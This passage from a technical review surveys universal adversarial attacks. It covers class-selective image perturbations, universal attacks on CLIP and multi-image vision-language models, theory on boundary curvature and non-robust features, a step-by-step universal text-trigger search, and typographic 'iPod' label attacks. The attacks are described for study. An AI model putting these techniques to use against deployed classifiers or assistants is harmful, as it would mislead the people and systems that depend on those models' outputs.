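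In a targeted version of either approach, the attacker chooses the dominant label t and lowers the average loss for it instead of raising the loss for the correct label. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that one pattern is unlikely to send different images to different chosen labels, so in practice each pattern has a single target.

### Attacking one class and sparing the rest

A classifier that suddenly gets nearly everything wrong will attract attention, so *CD-UAP* looks for a perturbation that affects only some classes. Zhang and colleagues first tried the obvious method of computing v only from images of the classes under attack. When they attacked five classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, accuracy fell by 63.2 points on those five and by 53.7 points on the other 95, even though they used no images from those 95 to compute v. This is stronger evidence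 than the dominant labels that a fixed pattern tends to disturb the whole decision rule unless something prevents it.

Adding a second loss that penalizes errors on the spared classes partly protected them from the perturbation. Half of each batch came from the attacked classes and half from the others. With this loss, accuracy fell by 48.8 points on the attacked classes and 17.3 points on the others. On ImageNet, the researchers attacked small groups of related classes, with very uneven results. For aircraft on ResNet-152, accuracy fell by 78.7 points, compared with 16.1 for all other classes. For space objects on VGG-16, the attack was barely selective, with drops of 20.0 and 18.5 points.

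Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, also chose a single label for images of one source class to receive. Akhtar and colleagues had the same aim but used a different algorithm, which rescales the gradients from the two groups of images so that neither group dominates. Both allowed changes of up to 15 units per pixel. In the table, leakage is the share of images from other classes that also receive the chosen label.

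| Attack | Source images given the chosen label | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no loss for spared classes (Benz and colleagues) | Nearly 100% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet, average of four networks (Benz and colleagues) | About 75% | 16% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 (Akhtar and colleagues) | 80.6% | 29.9% |
| One pair of traffic signs, VGG-16 (Benz and colleagues) | 100% | 1.1% |
| Five pairs of faces (Akhtar and colleagues) | 81.6% | 1.9% |

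If the attacker adds the pattern to every image, the ImageNet results don't really support Benz and colleagues' description of their attack as covert. The validation set has 50 images per class. At the average rates, the pattern would make the classifier assign the chosen label to about 38 images of the source class and about 8,000 others. An attacker can reduce leakage by accepting a lower success rate. In one ImageNet test, doubling the weight on the spared classes cut leakage from 21.4% to 9.0% and lowered success only from 94% to 90%. At ten times the original weight, the attack no longer worked.

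The results for traffic signs and faces are much more convincing. Benz and colleagues suggest that signs are easier because all signs of one class look alike. That can't be the whole explanation, since leakage was still below 2% for faces, where the photographs of each person vary widely in expression, appearance and conditions.

These attacks lie between input-specific and universal perturbations. Benz and colleagues observe that shrinking the source class to a single image turns their method into an ordinary targeted attack, and widening it to the whole dataset gives a targeted universal perturbation. The attacker needs to know which class an input belongs to, but not the exact input.

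A perturbation can still be selective without treating each image individually, because even the uniform bonuses of a linear classifier can single out one class. Suppose v lowers every image's score for the source class by 8 and raises its score for the chosen label by 3. A source-class image that scores 12 for its own class, 2 for the chosen label and 4 for a third class ends up with 4, 5 and 4, so it receives the chosen label. An image of the third class with scores of 3, 2 and 12 ends up with −5, 5 and 12 and keeps its label. Leakage then comes from images of other classes whose lead over the chosen label was less than 3. A smaller bonus for the chosen label would reduce this leakage but also relabel fewer source images.

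### Vision-language models

Recent universal attacks often target models that handle images and text together. Some of these models, such as CLIP, work much like classifiers. CLIP scores how well an image matches each caption in a set and picks the highest-scoring one. Since there are no fixed classes whose boundaries attackers can target, they usually push the model's internal representation of the altered image away from those of the original image and its caption.

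In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) combine an image pattern that changes each pixel by at most 12 units with a universal text change that replaces one word in each caption. To find the replacement words, they mask each word in the training captions, measure how much the representation changes, and then try the most influential words in other sentences. To keep the search for the image pattern from settling on a poor solution, they use the gradient from the previous step and an estimate of the gradients in the next few steps. Looking two steps ahead raised the computing time from 229 to 553 seconds, which is still modest for a pattern that works on new images without further computation.

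With full access to a version of CLIP, the attack succeeded on 90.55% of searches for an image's caption and 95.72% of searches for the image that fits a caption. C-PGC, a 2025 attack that trains generators for both images and text, reached 87.98% and 89.69% in the same tests. Most of the effect on searches for captions came from the image. The image pattern alone succeeded 80.49% of the time, and the replaced word alone succeeded 36.32% of the time.

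When a model answers questions about several images, an attacker may control only some of them. An advertiser, for instance, can alter an advertisement but not the rest of the web page on which a model sees it. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) therefore learns two patterns, each for one image in the input, and leaves the other images clean. The training lowers the probability of the correct answer. It also uses a "contagious" part of the loss to encourage the model to attend to the altered images while it processes the clean ones. Another part weakens the link between an image and its number in the prompt, so that the attack depends less on the order of the images. Removing these two parts cut the success rate by about 5 to 10 points on three benchmarks, so most of the attack's success came from the more conventional parts of the loss.

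Ishmam and colleagues used a model called Mantis-CLIP to make the patterns, again changing each pixel by at most 12 units. On that model, their attack succeeded on an average of 71.9% of questions across five benchmarks, compared with 51.5% for the strongest earlier attack. Across Mantis-CLIP and six models they had not used to make the patterns, the averages were 75.8% and 56.3%. On one benchmark, Mantis Eval, their success rate on Mantis-CLIP was 73.43%, compared with 51.66% for C-PGC and 52.82% for X-Transfer, two attacks from 2025.

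These rates are not comparable with the fooling rates on ImageNet, because Ishmam and colleagues count any incorrect answer as a success, without excluding questions the model would have got wrong anyway. Attacks usually weaken on a new model, but this one appears to work at least as well on all six other models as on the one it was made for, and the way successes are counted could explain that. It also makes some rates look more impressive than they are. On NLVR2, where the model judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of images, the attack on Mantis-CLIP scored 52.73%, but random guessing would be wrong about half the time. The attack is a real improvement on earlier ones, which scored between 19% and 31% there, but it only lowers the model's accuracy to about the level of guessing.

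## Why the same signal moves many inputs

A universal perturbation computed from one set of photographs also changes the labels of photographs outside that set, so the classifier must respond to very different images in similar ways. Some researchers attribute this to the decision boundary, which may have a similar orientation or curvature near many images. Others attribute it to the features that raise each class's score. The two explanations overlap, since an input crosses a boundary when one class's score overtakes another's.

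### Perpendiculars in a small subspace

The decision boundary's orientations near different images must be related. If they were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as the random noise that changes most labels. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reports that this noise has a length of about 20,000 for ImageNet, while the paper's universal perturbations have a length of 2,000.

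For many validation images, the researchers computed r(x), the shortest perturbation that moves the image to CaffeNet's decision boundary. Each r(x) is perpendicular to the boundary at the point it reaches. To measure how these perpendiculars are related, the researchers scaled each r(x) to length one, made the vectors the columns of a matrix, and computed its singular value decomposition. This finds the direction that accounts for as much of the matrix as possible, then the next best direction at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction has a singular value that measures its importance. For a two-class linear classifier, one direction is enough because all the columns lie along the same line. CaffeNet's columns did not all lie along one line, but their singular values fell quickly, whereas those of random columns fell slowly. Most of the perpendiculars therefore lie close to a subspace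 with far fewer dimensions than the image.

A random vector from this subspace should change more labels than ordinary noise of the same length because it has no component along directions that the perpendiculars hardly use. The researchers drew one of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 directions and tested it on images not used to find those directions. It changed nearly 38% of the labels, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random vector of the same length. The full algorithm, which searches for a good direction instead of taking a random one, changed 85%. The subspace therefore accounts for only part of the effect, but it helps to explain why the algorithm can work from so few images, since a few hundred perpendiculars may be enough to locate the subspace roughly.

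In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a version of this argument for boundaries that are flat near each image. For simplicity, they set every image's distance from the boundary to 1. If the perpendiculars all lie in a subspace of m dimensions, a random vector of length ρ in that subspace typically has a component of about ρ/√m along any one of them. A length of a few times √m is therefore enough to reach the boundary for most images. Since random vectors of this length succeed on most images on average, at least one vector must do so. The theorem states that some vector no longer than

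√(em)/δ, with e ≈ 2.718,

changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the images when the attacker either adds or subtracts it. For m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 82 times the distance to the boundary. Random noise in an ImageNet picture needs about 400 times that distance.

The theorem lets the attacker add or subtract the perturbation, so the attacker would have to know which sign suits each image, as in the linear example at the start. The theorem also doesn't explain why real universal perturbations are so small. A linear classifier's perpendiculars span at most L − 1 dimensions for L classes, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that a deep network typically needs more dimensions than it has classes, which makes the bound large.

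### Directions in which the boundary curves

If the boundary is flat, an input that moves sideways, at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary, never reaches it. If the boundary is instead a circle of radius 5 that encloses the input, and its nearest point is at distance 1, the input is 4 from the centre. A sideways step of 3 in either direction then reaches the circle, because 3² + 4² = 5². If the radius is 2.5 and the nearest point is still at distance 1, a sideways step of 2 is enough.

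Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the boundary positively curved when it bends around the input like this. If it does so in the same direction for most images, an attacker can move every image that way without knowing where its nearest boundary point is or which sign to use. Their second theorem assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary has a curvature of at least κ, for most directions in the subspace and almost all images. There is then a universal perturbation no longer than

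√(2 ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ,

again in units of the distance to the boundary. It changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of the images, where β is the largest share of directions in the subspace that lack this curvature for any of these images. The second term corresponds to the sideways step in the example, which grows roughly as the square root of the radius. The first term allows for a random vector that happens to point slightly away from the nearest part of the boundary. With κ = 0.1, m = 50 and δ = 0.1, the total is about 6.6. Random noise in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, needs about 55.

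The proof also suggests a way to construct these perturbations, because it draws vectors at random from the subspace. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took LeNet, a small network, and found the nearest boundary points of 100 CIFAR-10 training images. At each point they computed the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the boundary curves. They averaged these matrices and kept the directions with the greatest positive curvature. Random vectors from these directions changed the labels of nearly 85% of validation images, at one fifth of the length that ordinary noise needs to fool most images. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images.

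Random vectors from the subspace of perpendiculars did worse on LeNet at the same length. This is much better evidence for curvature than the gap between LeNet's 85% and CaffeNet's 38%, since those figures come from different networks and datasets. The researchers also drew cross-sections of the boundary. It curved strongly along perturbations from the 2016 algorithm, even though that algorithm doesn't use curvature, and was nearly flat in random directions.

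The theorem proves that small universal perturbations exist wherever such a subspace does. It doesn't prove that every network has such a subspace, or that curvature is the only possible cause. The measurements on LeNet support the assumption but don't fully establish it, because they show only that the average curvature at the boundary points of 1,000 validation images is positive. The theorem needs a bound that holds for almost every image, across the whole region that the perturbation might cross. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) also point out in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that a network made of linear pieces has a boundary made of flat pieces, so its curvature is zero or undefined everywhere. The measured curvature belongs to a smooth surface that approximates those pieces.

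### Scores along a fixed direction

Jetley and colleagues found curved directions for each class in much the same way. They then varied the amount of one fixed pattern in each of many images and plotted how a class's score changed. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, one pattern, which they describe as "stray gashes", raised the score for "frog" and changed the network's classification of a bird to "frog", whether they added or subtracted it. A second pattern lowered the score for "ship" in both directions. A third, from a direction in which the boundary was nearly flat, did not change the network's classification of a truck.

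The curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. For a pattern u of length one, this means that the score of class k behaves roughly as

fₖ(x + tu) ≈ g(a + t) + h,

where a is the amount of the pattern already in the image and h depends on everything else in it. Adding the pattern changes the score by g(a + t) − g(a), so the rest of the image hardly matters. In a linear classifier g is a straight line, and the change is the fixed bonus described in the previous section. In these networks g was often close to symmetrical, which is how a pattern can raise the same score with either sign. Jetley and colleagues had searched for each direction with a particular class in mind, and moving along it did favour that class. This gives a simpler account of dominant labels than the idea that some classes occupy large regions of image space.

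The network has learned to respond to these curved directions because they help it classify, on test images as well as training images. Jetley and colleagues projected images onto small sets of directions, which removes everything else in the picture, and measured the network's accuracy on what remained. A relatively small number of the most curved directions per class was often enough for the network to classify nearly as well as before, while the flattest directions were much less useful.

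DeepFool and FGSM perturbations, which are computed for single inputs, lay mostly in the subspaces that mattered for accuracy, as universal perturbations did. The researchers also extracted the main directions from the DeepFool perturbations of many images, and the network kept most of its accuracy on images projected onto those directions. When they confined DeepFool's steps to chosen subspaces, it found short perturbations only if the subspace included directions that the network used to classify.

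A test on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, shows that the two roles are hard to separate. Shrinking the images from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarging them again removed some fine detail. Accuracy fell only from 57.75% to 55.80%, while the success rate of DeepFool perturbations made for the unmodified network fell from 100% to 32.75%. But tripling the length of the perturbations raised the rate to 88.95%, and they were still only about 0.6% as long as the images.

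The first layers of a network may partly explain this. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) summarizes work that approximates a network's response to a small perturbation by its Jacobian, a matrix showing how strongly each input coordinate affects each output of a layer. Early layers typically detect edges and textures, which appear in all kinds of pictures, so a pattern that strongly affects these detectors could disturb the later layers whatever the picture shows.

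### A perturbation with and without its image

Jetley and colleagues' results suggest that a universal perturbation has an effect largely independent of the image. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They gave VGG-19 an image alone, a perturbation alone, and the two added together, and recorded all 1,000 class scores each time. They then calculated the Pearson correlation coefficient between the scores for the sum and the scores for each part. This coefficient is 1 for a perfect increasing linear relation and 0 for no linear relation.

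The first test of the method used two ordinary photographs added together. The network's scores for the sum had a correlation of 0.88 with its scores for one photograph and 0.19 with those for the other, and it gave the sum the first photograph's label, "wood rabbit". Among 1,000 random pairs, the sum received the label of one of its two photographs in 445 cases, and in 96% of these that photograph was the one with the higher correlation. In the other 555 pairs, the sum received a third label and the two correlations were closer together, averaging 0.63 and 0.33. The measure therefore works well when one part of the sum clearly dominates.

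For the main tests, they used one randomly chosen image and, for the targeted attacks, the label "sea lion".

| Signal added to the image | Correlation of the sum with the image alone | Correlation of the sum with the signal alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise (standard deviation of a tenth of the pixel range) | 0.91 | Low |
| Targeted universal perturbation | Close to 0 | Higher than for the image |
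| Untargeted universal perturbation | Lower than for the signal | Higher than for the image, by a smaller margin |
| Input-specific perturbation | Higher than for the signal | Low |

When Zhang and colleagues added a targeted universal perturbation to a photograph, the network's scores for the sum were almost unrelated to its scores for the photograph alone, although a person would mainly see the photograph. They conclude that the universal perturbation contains features and that the image behaves like noise added to them. An input-specific perturbation gave nearly the opposite result. The scores for the sum still resembled those for the image and were largely unrelated to those for the perturbation alone, yet the label changed. Zhang and colleagues infer that such a perturbation forms features only in combination with its own image.

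One image, one network and one target class are a narrow basis for a general claim, though Zhang and colleagues report further combinations in their supplementary material. If images are only noise to a universal perturbation, the choice of images used to compute it should hardly matter. They tested this prediction more widely by computing targeted perturbations for VGG-16 from two unrelated collections, one of everyday objects and one of places, and applying them to ImageNet. On average over eight target classes, 74.7% of the images received the target label with the perturbations computed from objects, and 73.4% with those computed from places. Training on ImageNet's own images was only marginally better, but plain white images and random noise gave worse results. Computing the perturbation evidently requires some of the structure of real photographs, so calling the images "noise" is an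 overstatement.

### Recognizable shapes and shifted patterns

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) compared two attacks that differed only in whether each image had its own perturbation or all images shared one. Both attacks used PGD with the same budget and aimed for a chosen label. Both were run on the same ResNet-18, which sorted ImageNet pictures into ten broad classes such as "bird", "feline" and "truck".

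When magnified, the universal perturbations contained patches that resembled the target class, such as the head of a bird. To test whether these patches caused the misclassification, Park and colleagues cut 64 random squares of 80 by 80 pixels out of a perturbation and tested each one separately. The squares that most often produced the target label also looked most like the target. They found no recognizable regions in the input-specific perturbations. The researchers judged the resemblance themselves, although Zhang and colleagues independently noticed shapes like sea lions in their perturbations for the sea lion label.

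Park and colleagues then shifted perturbations relative to the images, wrapping any part that left one edge around to the opposite edge. Input-specific perturbations shifted by more than eight pixels produced the target class only 10% of the time, which is chance with ten classes. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect after much larger shifts.

Park and colleagues show that this difference largely follows from universality, so it need not indicate a separate mechanism. A perturbation that works on most images should also work on an image shifted to the left. Shifting the perturbed image back to the right restores the original image but leaves the perturbation shifted to the right. If the classifier's output doesn't depend on the position of objects, it stays the same, so the shifted perturbation works too.

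An input-specific perturbation can also remain effective when it moves with its image. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to images together with their PGD perturbations. The attacked network still gave the target label in 95.1% of cases. The perturbation has to be correctly aligned with its own image, wherever the two lie in the frame.

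### Features in input-specific perturbations

It is fairly safe to conclude from these findings that a universal perturbation exploits features the classifier uses everywhere. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), for example, takes the existence of universal perturbations as evidence of "systemic vulnerabilities". It is harder to conclude that an input-specific perturbation exploits an accident of the boundary near a single input, because that claim conflicts with a well-known experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

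They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that its value tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. For example, a faint texture common in pictures of cats could be non-robust if a small perturbation can add it to a picture of a dog.

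To find out whether input-specific perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. They took each training image and picked a target class at random.
2. They computed a small perturbation that made a standard network assign the image to that class.
3. They stored the perturbed image under the target label, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat".

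They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% after normal training. If the perturbations had exploited only accidents of the first network, the new one should have learned almost nothing useful.

A small perturbation might also slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, and the new network could have learned from those instead. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Gabriel Goh found a small amount of this leakage. A second version of their experiment largely rules out this explanation. They gave all the images in each class the label of one fixed other class, so that all dogs, say, were labeled "cat". A network that learned only from the visible shapes would then call ordinary dogs cats. The new network still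 reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

So input-specific perturbations carry information that holds across a whole dataset. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a single such perturbation means little on its own, because the new networks were trained on each perturbation only in combination with the image it was made for. The experiment shows that these combinations contain features of the target class, as Zhang and colleagues propose.

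Some input-specific perturbations are accidental. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn to classify. Crawford and colleagues call these "adversarial bugs" and devised a way to estimate how common they are. They attacked one network and tested the perturbed images on four others that differed from it only in their random starting parameters. If the average output of the four changed about as much as it would between real images of the two classes, they concluded that the perturbation had altered features of the data. If the average output hardly changed, they concluded that the perturbation had exploited a peculiarity of the first network.

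On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of successful perturbations were bugs when the budget was very small, but most relied on features when it was larger. Bugs were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues designed perturbations to work on one network but not on its siblings, then applied the same random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes. Only 3.9% of the images kept the target label, and 85.7% went back to their correct one. They expect perturbations to lie on a continuous scale between bugs and features. Their method assumes that networks with different starting parameters learn similar boundaries, which may not be true for some architectures.

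### One image, two images, many images

Park and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with universal perturbations. The new network learned much less from these than from input-specific perturbations, even though universal perturbations contain recognizable pieces of the target class. In the ten-class ImageNet task, its accuracy was 23.2% with universal perturbations and 74.5% with input-specific ones, compared with 10% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 23.3% and 64.3%.

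Accuracy that low could come from leakage alone, so Park and colleagues also ran the version in which visible shapes point to the wrong class. With a per-pixel budget of 8/255, accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1%, which is still above chance. Universal perturbations therefore contain some weak non-robust features that help with classification. Universal perturbations for the same label look much alike, but this lack of variety doesn't seem to be the main reason the features are weak, since using more distinct perturbations improved accuracy only marginally.

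The two kinds of perturbation still differ in how much they depend on the image. Both mostly use directions that the classifier relies on for ordinary inputs. An input-specific perturbation combines these directions to suit one image and stops working when it is not aligned with that image. A universal perturbation must leave out anything that works only in particular images, so it is a cruder pattern that can outweigh the content of most images. This would explain why universal perturbations are easier to recognize, yet a new network learns less from them.

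Even this difference is one of degree. Park and colleagues computed perturbations that each had to work on a whole group of images, varied the size of the group, and trained a new network on the results for each size.

| Images sharing each perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network on ordinary images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

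The drop from one image to two is surprisingly large. Sharing a perturbation seems to change what it contains, perhaps because it has to work with different features in each image. The smaller share of the budget for each image doesn't explain the drop. When Park and colleagues computed perturbations for single images with half the budget, the new network reached 76.6%, slightly more than with the full budget. The recognizable shapes became obvious only when about 64 or more images shared a perturbation, well after most of the useful training signal had gone.

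## Words and written labels that override the rest of the input

The universal perturbations in the previous section contain faint features of the class they push images towards. An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change can add an obvious one instead, such as a word in a text or a written label in a photograph. The addition determines the answer if the classifier gives it enough weight relative to the rest of the input.

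### Searching for trigger words

Wallace and colleagues gave their search for triggers the same objective as a targeted universal perturbation, with words in place of pixel changes:

minimize the average of L(ỹ, f(t; x)) over many texts x.

Here t is the trigger, x is the text that follows it, f is the classifier, and L is the loss for the chosen label ỹ. Like HotFlip, the search makes substitutions guided by the gradient:

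1. Put a filler trigger such as "the the the" before every text in a batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each trigger word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model) and average it over the batch.
3. Use this gradient to estimate how much each word in the vocabulary would lower the loss in that position, and shortlist the most promising ones.
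4. Run the model with the shortlisted words, keep the best, and repeat with a new batch.

Averaging the loss over many texts favours words that lower it a little on most of them. If a word lowers the loss by 3 on one review but raises it by 0.5 on each of nine others, the average loss rises by 0.15 and the search rejects the word.

Longer triggers reduce accuracy more. A one-word trigger cut a film-review classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 46%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%. Wallace and colleagues excluded opinion words from the triggers because putting "amazing" before a negative review would be an uninteresting way to get a positive label.

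The sentence pairs mentioned earlier come from a dataset called SNLI, where one word before the second sentence is enough. Wallace and colleagues summarize the result as a fall in accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. The first figure is the average of three models without a trigger, one of which played no part in the search. Averaged over the same models and the five best words, accuracy with a trigger was 0.64%. The answers of one model show that each word pushes in its own direction:

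| Word added | True label | Answered entailment | Answered neutral | Answered contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Entailment | 89.46% | 8.58% | 1.96% |
| "nobody" | Entailment | 0.15% | 0.42% | 99.43% |
| "sad" | Entailment | 0.50% | 94.19% | 5.31% |
| "championship" | Entailment | 0.06% | 98.40% | 1.54% |
| None | Contradiction | 5.10% | 10.10% | 84.80% |
| "joyously" | Contradiction | 0.03% | 29.04% | 70.93% |

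Contradiction pairs were much harder to attack. The five best words lowered accuracy on them by an average of only 8 to 19 points, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models answer "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. A fixed word can't exploit this, because it doesn't increase the overlap in any particular pair. That would explain why triggers rarely produce "entailment", but not why "joyously" changed the answer to "neutral" on so few contradiction pairs when "championship" did so on nearly all entailment pairs. Perhaps the correct answer outscores the others by a wider margin on contradiction pairs.

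### What triggers reveal about the data and the model

To rank SNLI's words by their association with each label, as described earlier, Wallace and colleagues used pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))].

The ratio is 1 if the word and the label are unrelated. Suppose a third of all pairs are contradictions, but 90% of the sentences containing a certain word belong to contradiction pairs. The ratio is then 2.7 and the PMI is about 1. Wallace and colleagues added 100 to the counts, which stops a rare word from reaching the top of the list by chance.

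The ten words the search found for "contradiction" all ranked in the top 3% for that label. They include "sleeping", "cats" and "aliens" as well as negations, probably because people who had to write a sentence contradicting a description of a scene often used the same few ideas. The match was looser for the other labels. "Adoptive", a trigger for "neutral", ranked only at the 27th percentile, so the search also finds words that this simple count would miss.

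A high rank alone doesn't prove that the association causes the errors. Choosing words by their rank and then testing them, as Wallace and colleagues did with "no", gives stronger evidence. "No" is a slightly awkward example, because putting it before "people are outside" makes a sentence that does contradict a picture of people outside. "Tv" and "naked", also near the top of the list, don't negate the sentence after them. "Tv" cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 1.45%, and "naked" cut it to 3.77%, so the model must have relied on the association in the dataset.

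Wallace and colleagues treat triggers as evidence about a model's global behaviour, the general patterns that link its inputs to its outputs. A trigger that works on nearly every text can't depend on the details of any one text, so it points to one of these general patterns.

Wallace and colleagues attacked models that answer a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. Inserting "new york" alone into the paragraph made one model select it for 16.9% of "where" questions. Surrounding it with trigger words, including "where", raised this to 46.7%. With "los angeles" in place of "new york" and the same surrounding words, the rate was 49.2%, so the surrounding words mattered more than the particular city. When they cut every question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96.0% of "why" questions.

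They conclude that the models rely heavily on the type of answer a question calls for and on the words next to a candidate answer. The shortened questions exaggerate this reliance somewhat, since they omit information that could have led the model to the right answer. With the full questions, the triggers failed more than half the time. The argument about global behaviour is therefore more convincing for SNLI, where one word determined the prediction for almost every entailment pair.

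### Triggers that read like English

A phrase like "zoning tapping fiennes" is obvious gibberish, which makes it easier to detect. The 2026 paper *Universal Adversarial Triggers* adapts the search to produce more natural phrases. It takes 100 candidates for each position and keeps those that fit a common pattern of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun. It then ranks the phrases by

classifier loss − 0.00005 × perplexity,

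leaving out a constant that doesn't affect the order. Perplexity measures how improbable a phrase is according to GPT-2, a language model. Here the loss is for the correct label, so a higher value means a more damaging trigger. The loss ranged from 0 to 5 and perplexity from 0 to 100,000, so the penalty for the least natural phrases could cancel out the largest loss.

The search produced phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which cut accuracy on positive film reviews from 91% to as little as 4%. For negative reviews, it found phrases such as "wondrously radiant vitality", which cut accuracy from 89% to 12%.

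These figures look much better than the 29.1% for "zoning tapping fiennes", but the new search allowed the openly emotional words that Wallace and colleagues had barred. When the original search allowed such words, it found "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews to 8.6%. Even "bad bad bad", which needs no search, cut it to 38%. It is also unclear whether the classifier is wrong, since a review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and then praises the film is at best mixed, and a person might also call it negative. The paper shows that a trigger can be grammatical and still very effective, but it doesn't show that a natural phrase without emotional words would work as well.

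### Written labels and CLIP

The equivalent attack on images uses writing inside the picture. OpenAI researchers demonstrated it in 2021 on CLIP, the company's model for matching images to captions. In their best-known example, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod because of a handwritten note saying "iPod".

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) called these "typographic attacks" in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. When they wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. They also found individual units in CLIP that respond to both the picture and the written form of an idea, including one that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, which announced the findings, activating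 this unit with dollar signs made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

The weakness follows from how CLIP learns. It was trained on 400 million images from the internet, paired with the text that accompanied them. Training brings the representation of each image closer to that of its own caption and moves it away from those of other captions. If a photograph of a shop includes the shop's name and the caption repeats it, reading the name is an easy way to match the two. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) cites an estimate that half the images in LAION-2B, a dataset used to train open versions of CLIP, contain text. The training objective rewards reading this text whether it names the main object or merely appears beside it.

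Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced how this information builds up inside five versions of CLIP. They added a wrong class name to each image and trained linear classifiers on the model's internal representation at every layer to predict either the object or the added word. Information about the object accumulated gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers. By the last layer, the word was recoverable with over 99% accuracy in every model. CLIP therefore compares the captions with a final representation that contains both the object and the word. Forcing a choice between "apple" and "iPod" also makes the problem worse, since neither caption fully describes an apple with a note on it.

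### How often written labels succeed

The attack still works on undefended models. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, measured how often five versions of CLIP recognized the object correctly. The table gives the averages:

| Test set | Source of the misleading text | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | None added | Not comparable | 81.5% |
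| RTA-100 | Real and computer-generated labels | 1,000 | 55.1% |
| Disentangling | Sticky notes on everyday objects | 171 | 45.6% |
| PAINT | Sticky notes on everyday objects | 110 | 55.1% |
| ImageNet-100-Text-D | Neon signs, billboards, watermarks and other text added by an image editor | 5,000 | 57.7% |

The test sets contain different objects, so the text may not explain the whole gap. Hufe and colleagues made a closer comparison by adding text to ImageNet-100 itself. Accuracy fell from about 74% to 47% for the smallest model and from 85% to 62% for the largest. The second-largest model had the biggest drop of the three, from 83% to 47%, so larger size didn't reliably protect against the attack.

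The results extend beyond CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies printed labels as an attack on a household robot, cites SCAM, a benchmark on which the accuracy of 99 vision-language models dropped by an average of 26%. Computer-generated text gave results close to those of real handwriting in SCAM, which makes the larger synthetic test sets more credible. Many of the larger models use CLIP to process images, and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that they remain vulnerable.

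### Which word works on which image

Some words override the image much more often than others, a difference that an average success rate doesn't show. Wang, Zhao and Larson tested 579 one-word class names on an open version of CLIP, using 30,940 ImageNet images that the model classified correctly without added text. They wrote each word in yellow eight times across every image. CLIP chose the class named by the added word on fewer than 5% of images for some words and more than 20% for others.

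Attacks succeeded less often when CLIP had been confident about the original image, and more often when the representations of the image and the word were already similar. Both results make sense if a written word adds a roughly fixed amount to the score of the class it names. Suppose a picture of a dragonfly scores 30 for "dragonfly", 27 for "lycaenid" (a kind of butterfly) and 18 for "sidewinder" (a kind of snake), and writing a class name on the picture adds 5 to that class's score. Writing "lycaenid" raises its score to 32, which beats "dragonfly", but writing "sidewinder" raises its score only to 23.

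Wang, Zhao and Larson used this pattern to attack sets of 579 images, using each word only once because the same word on every picture would look suspicious. Choosing words by their similarity to the image raised the success rate by 21% compared with random choice. The examples include "lycaenid" on a dragonfly and "ballplayer" on a baseball, but also "sidewinder" on a pizza, which shows that two things can be close in CLIP's representation even when they have little to do with each other. Giving the words that were strongest overall to the images that CLIP classified most confidently was hardly better than random choice, at least when each word could be used only once.

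The same word can go on any image, but an attacker who matches words to images does considerably better. The attack is therefore partly input-specific, although the attacker chooses from a list of words rather than computing a new pattern.

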